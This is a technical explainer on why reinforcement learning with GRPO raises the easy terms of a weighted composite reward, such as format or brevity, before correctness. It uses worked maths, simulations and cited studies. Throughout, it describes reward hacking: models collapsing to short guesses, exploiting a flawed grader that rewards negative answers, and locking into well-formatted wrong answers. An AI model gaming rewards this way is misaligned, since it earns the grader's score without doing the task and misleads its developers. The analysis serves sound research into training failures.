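# Why reinforcement learning optimizes the easiest term of a weighted composite reward first

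## Composite rewards and how GRPO turns scores into updates

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a large language model. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a grader (usually a program, sometimes a second model) scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers care about several properties of an answer, so they often score each property separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The sum is called a composite reward, each score in it is a term, and the weight on a term is its nominal weight. Correctness is nearly always one of the terms. Other terms reward a required output format, brevity, certain words, or writing in a particular language.

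Training on a weighted sum of rewards tends to raise the easy terms before the hard ones. A term is easy if the model already satisfies it some of the time and can do so more often with a small change in its output. Putting the answer in the right place is easy in this sense, unlike solving a competition problem. Developers usually try to protect the hard term by giving it a large nominal weight, but this often fails.

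*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and a set of hard math problems. One copy of the model received a point only for a correct final answer. A second copy received the average of that point and another point for answers shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the first copy worked for 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. The second used eight tokens to write a boxed 1, with no working. The model was capable of a short correct solution, because a third copy found one under a different reward rule.

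The same thing happened across the held-out problems. Li and colleagues measured pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four tries. The copy trained on correctness alone reached 0.481. The copy trained on the average reached 0.138, no better than the untrained model's 0.140, and its answers averaged nine tokens. Another copy, trained on 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, reached 0.202. Its gain over the untrained model was less than a fifth of the gain from training on correctness alone, even though its reward weighted correctness nine times as heavily as brevity.

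### Why developers add the extra terms

One practical reason for the extra terms is that a grader has to find the answer before it can check it. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), which trains models to reason within a token budget, uses a weighted sum of correctness, length and format. Its verifier reads only the text between a pair of answer tags, so a correct result anywhere else earns no credit for correctness. Software that acts on a model's output also has to find the parts it needs. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call external tools and required separate tags for the reasoning, the call and the reply to the user. It gave a format point only if all the required fields appeared in the right order.

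Another reason to include a length term is that every token takes time and money to generate. The term's design affects how well very short answers score. *Train Long, Think Short* gives the highest reward at a target length and less on either side of it, so a trivially short answer earns little. Under the 200-token threshold of Li and colleagues, an eight-token guess earned the full length reward.

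Some reward terms are also there to make the output readable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical reasoning reward as a weighted mixture of answer, process and format scores minus penalties for unsafe content and length. According to the book, the format term helps extract the answer and makes it readable, but overweighting it risks "answer-template hacking". Language terms have a similar purpose, since users cannot check reasoning in a language they don't read. Keyword terms reward mentioning things that an answer ought to cover.

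*Video-FLAIR* (2026) uses a composite reward with seven terms, including correctness, format, obedience to an assigned reasoning mode, and cost. The weights are usually set in a line of a configuration file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows an example for TRL, a widely used open-source training library, that weights correctness at 1.0 and format at 0.5. Someone reading that line would reasonably expect correctness to count twice as much as format during training.

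### From scores to an update

Take a simple composite reward with two terms, both scored 0 or 1:

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{correctness} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

Suppose that before training, 2% of the model's answers are correct and 30% have the right format. These percentages are the terms' pass rates, the share of answers that satisfy each yes-or-no term. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, the average answer earns 0.018 from correctness and 0.030 from format, so most of the initial reward comes from format despite its smaller weight.

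An answer that the model samples during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Let the group have eight members, a common choice. The trainer now has eight answers and eight total scores, and has to turn them into a change of parameters. The standard way is the policy gradient, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use as the common form for nearly every method in their survey. Without the optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, it is

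$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the average reward that training is meant to raise, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes that answer more likely, and the reward $r(x,y)$ sets how far to move them. The trainer estimates the average from the rollouts it has.

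An answer the model never samples contributes nothing to the update, however high its reward would have been. The update also receives only one number per rollout, with no record of which reward term produced it. If a well-formatted wrong answer gets a positive multiplier, the update makes the whole text more likely, including the bad reasoning.

In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward before multiplying by it, so that answers better than the baseline become more likely and worse ones less likely. The difference is called the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and a constant multiplier therefore cancels out. The subtraction only reduces noise.

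Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network and uses the group's own mean reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. For rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$ the advantage is

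$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards, one for each rollout. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. The number is purely relative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* works through a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the half-right answer gets −0.30 because the group's mean is 0.625. In a weaker group the same answer would have had a positive advantage.

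Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and keeps $A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of each response, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. Researchers working on composite rewards mostly study the removal of the standard deviation on its own.

The table applies both rules to one possible group of eight under the 0.9/0.1 reward. The group's mean reward is 0.15 and its standard deviation is 0.324.

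| Rollouts in the group | Reward | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, right format | 1.0 | +0.85 | +2.62 |
| 2 wrong, right format | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 5 wrong, wrong format | 0 | −0.15 | −0.46 |

In this group the nominal weights work as intended. The correct answer gets a strong push upward, and good format on a wrong answer only softens the push downward. But such groups are uncommon early in training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same yes-or-no score as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. With eight rollouts, that is 85% for correctness at a 2% pass rate and 6% for format at a 30% pass rate. So in about 85% of groups the correctness term, which has the 0.9 weight, is zero for every rollout, and any update comes from format.

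GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each prompt's group of rollouts, though one variant omits this step. Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but doing it separately for each prompt creates what Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Suppose correctness is the only reward term. If one of eight rollouts is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38; if four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that nearly unanimous groups get larger advantages.

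This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that the model learns most from evenly split groups. They prove that for a yes-or-no reward, and for a given contrast between right and wrong answers, the size of a GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 for the one-in-eight group and 0.5 for the even split. Under Dr. GRPO it equals the square of the standard deviation, or 0.11 and 0.25. The even split moves the model more under both rules, but the gap is smaller under GRPO. With a composite reward, dividing by the standard deviation also changes each term's effective weight, meaning how strongly one unit of that term moves the model in a given update.

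### Order, loss and control

Accounts of this phenomenon tend to combine three claims. The order claim is that the easy term improves first. The loss claim is that it improves at the expense of the hard term. The control claim is that the nominal weights control neither the order nor the loss. Liu, Dong and colleagues combine the order and control claims when they write that a model often maximizes a much easier objective "regardless of the assigned weights". Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

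Showing that training optimizes the easiest term first requires a separate curve for each term, because the total reward rises whichever term is improving. Liu, Dong and colleagues logged such curves while training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 of 500 steps, both under GRPO and under their own alternative to it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook that draws on small-budget runs, lists the reward components as the first thing to check when the reward rises and the evaluation score falls. Theory and simulation are also relevant, since one can calculate from the pass rates which term the early updates favour.

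If "easy" means whichever term rose first, the claim that reinforcement learning optimizes the easiest term first is true by definition. The label therefore has to come from something measured before training, such as the starting pass rate. Intuition is a poor substitute because format might seem easier to learn than correctness, yet in the tool-calling runs of Liu, Dong and colleagues, GRPO without division by the standard deviation raised correctness and never learned the format.

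Training curves alone can't establish a lasting loss of correctness. In the mathematics runs just described, correctness dipped under both methods while the length score rose sharply. Under the alternative method, correctness then recovered and kept rising. Under GRPO, it recovered less well and began to decline after roughly 400 steps. These curves show the two terms competing early on, but not how far correctness would have risen without the length term. Measuring that requires a second model trained on correctness alone, with the same data and budget. Li and colleagues ran that comparison, so their drop from 0.481 to 0.138 is strong evidence of loss in their setting, though they built that setting for the purpose, with an extra term that a guess could satisfy.

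*GDEPO* (2026), which proposes another modification of GRPO, includes a proof that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage because of the other reward terms. This can happen with the 0.9/0.1 reward. If seven rollouts are correct and well formatted and the eighth is correct but badly formatted, the eighth scores 0.9 against a mean of 0.9875, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. The update then makes a correct answer less likely. With these weights, this happens only when most answers in the group are already right, so it probably isn't what ruined Li and colleagues' small model, which started out solving few problems.

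Testing whether reward weights control training requires a sweep, which repeats the same run with only the weights changed. The sweeps so far support a weaker claim than the usual one, that weights affect the result but a developer can't predict what a given setting will do. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the brevity term with a deliberately flawed grader that gave a point for any negative final answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all answers ended up negative at every weight they tried for that term, from 0.1 to 0.5, and smaller weights only delayed this. On the larger Qwen3-4B, correctness held up under the 0.9/0.1 split, with a pass@4 of 0.616 against 0.634 for correctness alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that cutting the weight of the length term from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, while cutting it to 0.25 visibly loosened the length limit on their hardest benchmark.

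Giving a reward term more weight can lower its score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that write formal descriptions of business processes, the syntax score was 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the total weight, compared with 0.926 under the reward without that emphasis. According to the paper, the lopsided weights destabilized training by making the reward less informative. Developers' training reports and customers' experience with hosted fine-tuning services can rarely show how changing the weights affects the scores, because they usually cover only the weights that were kept.

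## Theory: why the easiest term moves first

The effect is easiest to analyse under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. The average update then follows the gradient of the average reward. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so for the 0.9/0.1 reward

$$\nabla_\theta J = 0.9\,\nabla_\theta\, p_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,\nabla_\theta\, p_{\text{format}}$$

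where the two $p$'s are the pass rates. Each term contributes its own push, and its nominal weight multiplies that push, just as a developer would expect. But the weight has no influence on how large the push was to begin with, and that depends heavily on the pass rate.

### The signal from a yes-or-no term

Imagine that a single parameter $\theta$ sets how often the model satisfies a term, through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the pass rate is 50%, and at $\theta = -3.9$ it is 2%. A rollout that passes has an advantage of $1-p$ and one that fails has $-p$. The gradient of the log-probability happens to take the same two values. Averaging the product over passes and fails gives

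$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) uses the same one-parameter reduction to analyse GRPO. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general form, in which the gradient for each action is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. For a yes-or-no term, this product is again $p(1-p)$, which is also the term's variance. *LearnAlign* (2025) describes $p$ as how often the model sees a success and $1-p$ as the room left to improve, and explains that a useful signal needs both.

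The factor is 0.21 at a 30% pass rate and 0.0196 at 2%, so at the start of the running example, a unit of weight on format pushes about 11 times as hard as a unit of weight on correctness.

Some evidence for this factor comes from real language models, though it concerns questions rather than reward terms. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that without normalization the squared size of the gradient is at most the reward's variance times a factor for how strongly the answer's probability responds to the parameters. They trained small models mainly on the math questions with the highest $p(1-p)$. These runs matched the best test accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 points higher.

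*Manifold Bandits* (2026) warns that reward variance is only a proxy for the gradient, because prompts can differ in how the model's output responds to its parameters. The same should hold for reward terms. A format that the model produces 30% of the time could still be slow to learn if no small change to the parameters makes it more common.

### A worked example

Give correctness and format one such parameter each, start them at 2% and 30%, and let training run continuously. Each parameter grows at the rate $w\,p(1-p)$, where $w$ is the term's nominal weight. Since $1/[p(1-p)] = 2 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$, the time needed to move from one value of $\theta$ to another is

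$$t = \frac{1}{w}\Big[\,2\theta + e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta}\,\Big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}}$$

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the times mean anything.

| Time $t$ | Format pass rate (weight 0.1) | Correctness pass rate (weight 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 36 | 50% | 5% |
| 63 | 66% | 50% |
| 91 | 77% | 95% |
| 284 | 95% | 99% |

Format improves first. When half the answers have the right format, only 5% are correct. Correctness catches up at $t \approx 66$, with both terms near 67%, and then pulls ahead because its weight is larger. It reaches 95% at $t \approx 91$, while format, slowed by its small weight, takes until $t \approx 284$.

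At the start, the two parameters get similar pushes, 0.018 for correctness and 0.021 for format. The pass rates diverge much faster because a pass rate responds to its parameter by another factor of $p(1-p)$, so its speed is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$, as in Rad and colleagues' equations. Format's pass rate initially rises about 13 times as fast as correctness's, even though format has one ninth of the weight. For the two to rise equally fast at the start, correctness would need about 115 times the weight of format.

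The contrast is sharper with weights of 0.5 each. Format reaches 95% at $t \approx 57$, when correctness is only at 4%, and correctness doesn't pass 50% until $t \approx 114$. This is closer to the mathematics runs of Liu, Dong and colleagues, who weighted correctness and length equally and saw the length score reach its maximum in the first fifth of training.

However, the long flat start of the correctness curve depends on how training limits its steps. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyses an idealized trainer that is penalized for moving its distribution of answers away from the previous one. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Under that rule, a pass rate grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$ rather than its square, so $\theta$ climbs at a steady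 pace whatever the pass rate. When I apply this rule to the 0.9/0.1 reward, correctness reaches 50% in about half the time format needs.

With equal weights, the format term is still learned first because it starts with a higher pass rate. Heckel and colleagues' model assumes unlimited rollouts, but they note that at low pass rates the main difficulty is sampling enough answers to find a success, which further slows learning of a rare term. Rad and colleagues get the squared factor for plain GRPO and the single factor when they add a KL penalty, so the easy term's early lead is more robust without the penalty.

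### Rare successes in small groups

The $p(1-p)$ factor describes the average update, but a trainer uses only a few rollouts per prompt. In the running example, about 94% of groups of eight rollouts carry a signal about format, compared with about 15% for correctness, by Bay and Yearick's formula for signal-free groups.

Even that 15% is probably too high, because pass rates differ between questions. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) applies the same formula to each question's own pass rate. Suppose the model solves one question in ten 20% of the time and never solves the other nine. The average pass rate is still 2%, but only about 8% of groups contain a correct answer.

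Under Dr. GRPO the empty groups don't bias the average update, but they make the updates uneven. A group with one correct answer in eight gives a correctness signal of 0.109, about six times the average over all groups. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same pattern for yes-or-no rewards in general, where the model usually gets no signal and occasionally gets an outsized one.

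Rare success alone doesn't prevent learning. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on arithmetic puzzles with correctness as the only reward term. Using a method that, like Dr. GRPO, subtracts a baseline and doesn't rescale, they raised its solve rate from about 2.5% to about 74%. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 512 puzzles, so if the puzzles were equally hard, around 170 of the 512 groups in the first update contained at least one correct answer. The original set-up also had a 0.1 bonus for format, which they found unnecessary.

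A pass rate that starts at exactly zero stays at zero in Rad and colleagues' equations, because an answer with no initial probability never gains any during training.

### Scoring noise and within-group spread

A format check is a "low-variance" reward only in the sense that it has no scoring noise, since a rule that looks for a pair of tags always gives the same answer the same score. Early in training, its within-group spread, the standard deviation of the scores across the rollouts of one group, is larger than that of the correctness term. On average over many rollouts, the spread is about 0.46 for format at a 30% pass rate and 0.14 for correctness at 2%. The format term improves first because of this larger spread. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that a policy gradient carries no information when all the rollouts get identical rewards. The format term's spread shrinks only later, as the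 term approaches saturation.

Scoring noise has a separate effect, which Rad and colleagues work out for a grader that makes random mistakes. Under the plain weighted sum, this noise multiplies the term's signal by the share of right answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If a second model judges correctness and passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.8, so a nominal weight of 0.9 works like 0.72. The model being trained therefore learns less from the correctness scores, even though their spread in the logs rises from 0.14 to 0.32 because most of the answers that pass are now wrong.

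So a noisy correctness grader next to an exact format rule widens the format term's lead. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the noise shouldn't change where training ends up as long as the difference stays positive. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, and accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. The result assumes random mistakes. A systematic flaw that the model can learn to exploit, like the bonus for negative answers in Li and colleagues' second experiment, breaks that assumption. Rad and colleagues also acknowledge that error rates may drift as the model changes.

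### When an early lead does harm

In the worked example, each term has its own parameter, so the correctness curve would be identical if the developer deleted the format term and kept the 0.9. The format term can harm correctness only if the two terms are connected. In a language model they are connected in at least one way, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one.

We can sort answers into four kinds, by whether they are correct and whether they follow the format, and give each kind an adjustable score. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. We assume that correctness and format are independent at the start. The gradient of expected reward with respect to each kind's score is that kind's probability times its advantage.

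| Kind of answer | Starting share | Push, weights 0.9/0.1 | Push, weights 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 0.6% | +0.006 | +0.005 |
| Correct, unformatted | 1.4% | +0.012 | +0.005 |
| Wrong, formatted | 29.4% | +0.015 | +0.100 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 68.6% | −0.033 | −0.110 |

Under both settings, the update at first most strongly reinforces wrong answers in the right format. With the 0.9/0.1 weights, it starts to suppress these answers once the average reward passes 0.1, because they then score below average. Correctness rises throughout, and the early lead of format at worst delays it.

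With equal weights, the same formula instead makes the share of correct answers rise to about 2.3% and then fall below 1%, while the share of wrong but formatted answers rises above 95%. In this model, training on correctness alone could not cause that drop, because following the gradient of a single pass rate can't lower it. Correct formatted answers still have the highest reward, so correctness would eventually recover with unlimited sampling. But at a 1% pass rate, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so a real training run may well end before correctness recovers.

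*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence "shortcut lock-in" and reports a case from training. The run used GRPO, with its division by the standard deviation, on an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. If every prompt had the average pass rate, the share of groups of eight answers with none correct would have risen from 9% to 47%. The paper also points out that equal weights give a correct unformatted answer the same reward as a wrong formatted one, so the update treats the two alike.

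A length term conflicts with correctness more directly, because very short answers leave no room for working, and controlled runs have measured the resulting loss of accuracy. Verma describes a looser trade-off in a reward for tool-using agents, which added four scores for good conduct to the one for correctness. The sum shaped behaviour better than correctness alone, but agents could earn each term independently, and in Verma's experience "looking like a good agent is easier than being a right one".

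### Ray interference and later theory

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out most of this logic in *Ray Interference*, before anyone trained language models this way. They studied objectives that are sums of components and found two conditions under which an agent learns the components one at a time, with long plateaus in between. The components must interfere, so that a step that improves one worsens another. Progress on a component must also depend on current performance, as it does when an agent learns from data it generates itself.

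Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for choosing the action that fits the situation. One of the policy's parameters is a general preference for one action over the other, which both situations share. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates, each component's gradient is $J_k(1-J_k)$ times a fixed direction, the same factor as before. The shared parameter puts the two directions at odds, with a cosine of −0.5 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Write $s_k$ for the factor $J_k(1-J_k)$, and the first component changes at the rate

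$$\dot{J}_1 = s_1\,(2s_1 - s_2)$$

The weaker component's success rate, $s_1$, declines whenever $s_2$ is more than twice $s_1$. With success rates of 2% and 30%, the factors $s(1-s)$ are 0.0196 and 0.21, so the weaker component gets worse while the stronger one improves. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. Once the stronger component saturates, its gradient vanishes and the weaker one can start to learn, but by then the weaker one's success rate is lower than at the start and its learning signal is tiny.

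If the two directions have equal length, correctness falls when format's weighted signal, multiplied by the size of the negative cosine between the directions, exceeds correctness's weighted signal. In the running example with 0.9/0.1 weights, this requires a cosine below −0.84 at the start, which is close to outright opposition. With equal weights, a cosine of −0.1 is enough. A heavy weight on correctness therefore helps protect it from conflict, even though format still improves faster at first.

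Schaul and colleagues tested both conditions by removing each in turn. Giving each component its own network ended the interference, and the plateaus, where learning nearly stops, disappeared. They also disappeared under supervised learning, where the model learns from correct examples regardless of what it would have produced itself. The factor there is $1-J$ instead of $J(1-J)$, so a component at 2% gets a strong signal. With both conditions present and low starting performance, one run in five hit a plateau, and this was more likely when the components started far apart. With eight mutually interfering components, the time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

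The analogy with composite rewards is inexact because Schaul and colleagues' components are different situations, whereas the terms of a composite reward all score the same answer, and one good rollout can satisfy several of them. They also caution that plenty of complex reinforcement learning has no plateaus. Their suggested test, training a separate network on each component, resembles the correctness-only control run that Li and colleagues used.

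*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-action example of how a policy can get stuck. When the best action starts at 5% and a rival at 1%, training is close to optimal after 100 iterations. If those two starting values are swapped, it takes more than 7,000, and the best action's probability falls before it rises. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), Mei and Osband trace such delays to actions with negative advantages, whose updates can strengthen the dominant poor action. They scale each update by its advantage times how improbable the action was. This provably removes the problem when every action has its own parameter, but they also found a counterexample for shared parameters, which language models use.

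Rad and colleagues add that among several correct ways to answer, GRPO concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start. Li and colleagues' model may have settled on eight-token guesses for a similar reason. Short correct solutions existed, but the guesses were probably far more common at the start.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira et al., 2026) defines agreement between terms by the covariance of their scores, which is positive when answers that satisfy one term tend to satisfy the other. This definition is useful, but the paper's convergence theorem bounds the combined gradient and doesn't establish which term moves first.

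Learning the easy part first can also help with the harder parts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that trains on easy and hard problems together, with a reward only for the final result. The model learns the easy problems first, which makes slightly harder ones learnable. Progress is steady if the difficulty rises in small steps, but if it jumps, the model plateaus for a long time before improving again. The paper's experiments on multiplying increasingly long numbers followed the same pattern.

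The theory covers only one type of problem, so it applies to reward terms only where learning the easy term helps the model learn the hard one. Answer tags can help in this way when the grader reads only the text inside them, because a model that has learned the tags gets credit for every correct answer it finds. Learning to be brief doesn't help a model correctly solve problems that need several lines of working.

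## Theory and simulation: how group normalization changes the weights

Dr. GRPO keeps the nominal weights because it only subtracts the group's mean. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs from group to group. The division keeps the relative weights of the terms within a group but changes how much each group counts. Because groups differ in which terms vary, this changes the terms' overall weights.

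### One multiplier per group

Let $r_{k,i}$ be rollout $i$'s score on term $k$, and $w_k$ the term's nominal weight. The total reward is the weighted sum, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean score on term $k$ and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the total rewards in the group for prompt $x$. The effective weight of term $k$ is therefore $w_k/\sigma(x)$. Every term in the group has the same denominator, so the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 stays 9:1 inside every group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, describe the division in the same way, as a scaling coefficient that all the rollouts in a group share and that leaves the relative weights intact.

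The multiplier $1/\sigma(x)$ depends on the group. Under the 0.9/0.1 reward, it is 2 when half the answers satisfy both terms and half satisfy neither. It is 30 when all eight answers are wrong and only one has the right format.

The table works through three groups of eight.

| Group | $\sigma(x)$ | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division | Effective weight, correctness | Effective weight, format |
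|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, four formatted | 0.05 | +1, −1 | +0.05, −0.05 | 18 | 2.0 |
| All formatted, four correct | 0.45 | +1, −1 | +0.45, −0.45 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| One correct and formatted, three wrong but formatted, four neither | 0.320 | +2.62, −0.20, −0.51 | +0.84, −0.06 and −0.16 | 2.8 | 0.31 |

The mixed group behaves as the developer intended. The gap between a wrong formatted answer and a wrong unformatted one is 0.31, and the gap between a correct formatted answer and a wrong formatted one is 2.81, nine times as large.

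In the other two groups, normalization reduces the developer's 9:1 weighting of correctness over format to 1:1. A well-formatted answer in the all-wrong group gets an advantage of +1, and so does a correct answer in the all-formatted group. Without division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.05 and 0.45, which preserves the 9:1 ratio.

The cancellation is exact whenever only one term varies. If all the answers are wrong, the standard deviation of the total is the format weight times the within-group spread of format, $\sigma(x) = w_{\text{format}}\,\sigma_{\text{format}}$. The effective weight of format is then

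$$\frac{w_{\text{format}}}{w_{\text{format}}\,\sigma_{\text{format}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{format}}}$$

and the nominal weight has dropped out. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 changes nothing in these groups. Trainers do add a small constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero, and a tiny enough weight would eventually run into it. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, use 0.0001. With that constant, an evenly split format term still gets advantages of ±0.83 at a nominal weight of 0.001. So a developer who adds a very small bonus as a harmless tie-breaker is adding a full-strength reward in every group where nothing else varies.

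*EFRame* (2025) describes the same failure for length, format and entropy terms. When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the auxiliary terms determine the whole advantage, so the update can reward a wrong answer for being short or punish a right one for being long. The paper therefore uses plain yes-or-no rewards wherever possible.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts. Many trainers divide by one less than that number, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, notes that this is only a constant factor.

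### What the division does on average

How much this matters depends on how often such groups occur. If 2% of responses are correct and 30% pass the format check, independently, then about 80% of groups of eight contain no correct answer but include both passes and failures on format. The nominal weight of format has no effect in those groups.

We can also compute the average push on each term. In the model with one parameter per term, the push on a parameter equals the covariance between its term and the advantage, averaged over groups. The figures below are for groups of eight, with the same pass rates on every prompt. (Those without the division are an eighth lower than the large-group values of 0.021 and 0.018, because a small group's own mean absorbs part of each difference.)

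| Rule and weights (correctness/format) | Push on format | Push on correctness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division, 0.9/0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 0.9/0.1 | 0.36 | 0.050 | 7.2 |
| No division, 0.99/0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| GRPO, 0.99/0.01 | 0.35 | 0.050 | 7.0 |

Without the division, the two terms start out nearly equal, and cutting the format weight tenfold also cuts the push on format tenfold. With the division, format starts with a sevenfold lead, and the same cut barely reduces that lead. This is the clearest theoretical reason why lowering the weight of an easy term can fail to slow its learning.

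Part of the sevenfold lead comes from using small groups. Every prompt in this calculation is alike, so a group of several thousand rollouts would always contain about 2% correct answers, $\sigma(x)$ would be the same every time, and the ratio would fall back to 1.2. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn social conversation, proves more generally that as the group grows, the GRPO gradient approaches a positive multiple of the ordinary policy gradient, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

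Larger groups don't help when the prompts differ. In the earlier example, the model solves one prompt in ten 20% of the time and never solves the other nine. Even with unlimited rollouts, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.046 for the nine unsolved prompts and 0.363 for the solvable one. GRPO divides by $\sigma(x)$, which multiplies the advantages by about 22 on the unsolved prompts and by less than 3 on the solvable one. The push on format ends up 10.5 times the push on correctness, compared with 1.5 times without the division.

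Real problem sets fall between these cases. Bay and Yearick used the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics questions, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all incorrect. With a composite reward, such groups train only the other terms. They also show that small groups produce smaller updates on hard problems than larger groups would. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time needs about 69 rollouts to reach 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give.

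Dividing by the standard deviation helps when correctness is the only reward term. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO then optimizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average pass rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so very hard and very easy prompts gain influence. On Big-Math, their share of the update rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run over 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. With a composite reward, however, a prompt too hard to produce any correct answers can only push the model towards the right format, so its extra influence does not improve correctness.

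The division can also change where training settles when the terms conflict. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity, and calculates the mixture of answers at which training settles. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted this point by up to 0.19, and trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted point for groups of four and eight. The effect isn't universal. In training on a set of opinion-survey questions, GRPO with the division was indistinguishable from GRPO without it for groups of two, and slightly worse for groups of four.

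### Reward collapse

Liu and colleagues make a related criticism, which they call reward collapse. Their example has two rollouts and two yes-or-no terms of equal weight, so each rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.7071 and +0.7071, whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. The population version gives −1 and +1.) But when the other rollout satisfies neither term, a rollout that satisfies both should get a stronger push than a rollout that satisfies one.

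*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that with two rollouts, group normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The nominal weights then affect only how the answers rank. Weights of 0.9/0.1 and 0.51/0.49 both rank a correct unformatted answer above a wrong formatted one, so they give identical advantages for every possible pair.

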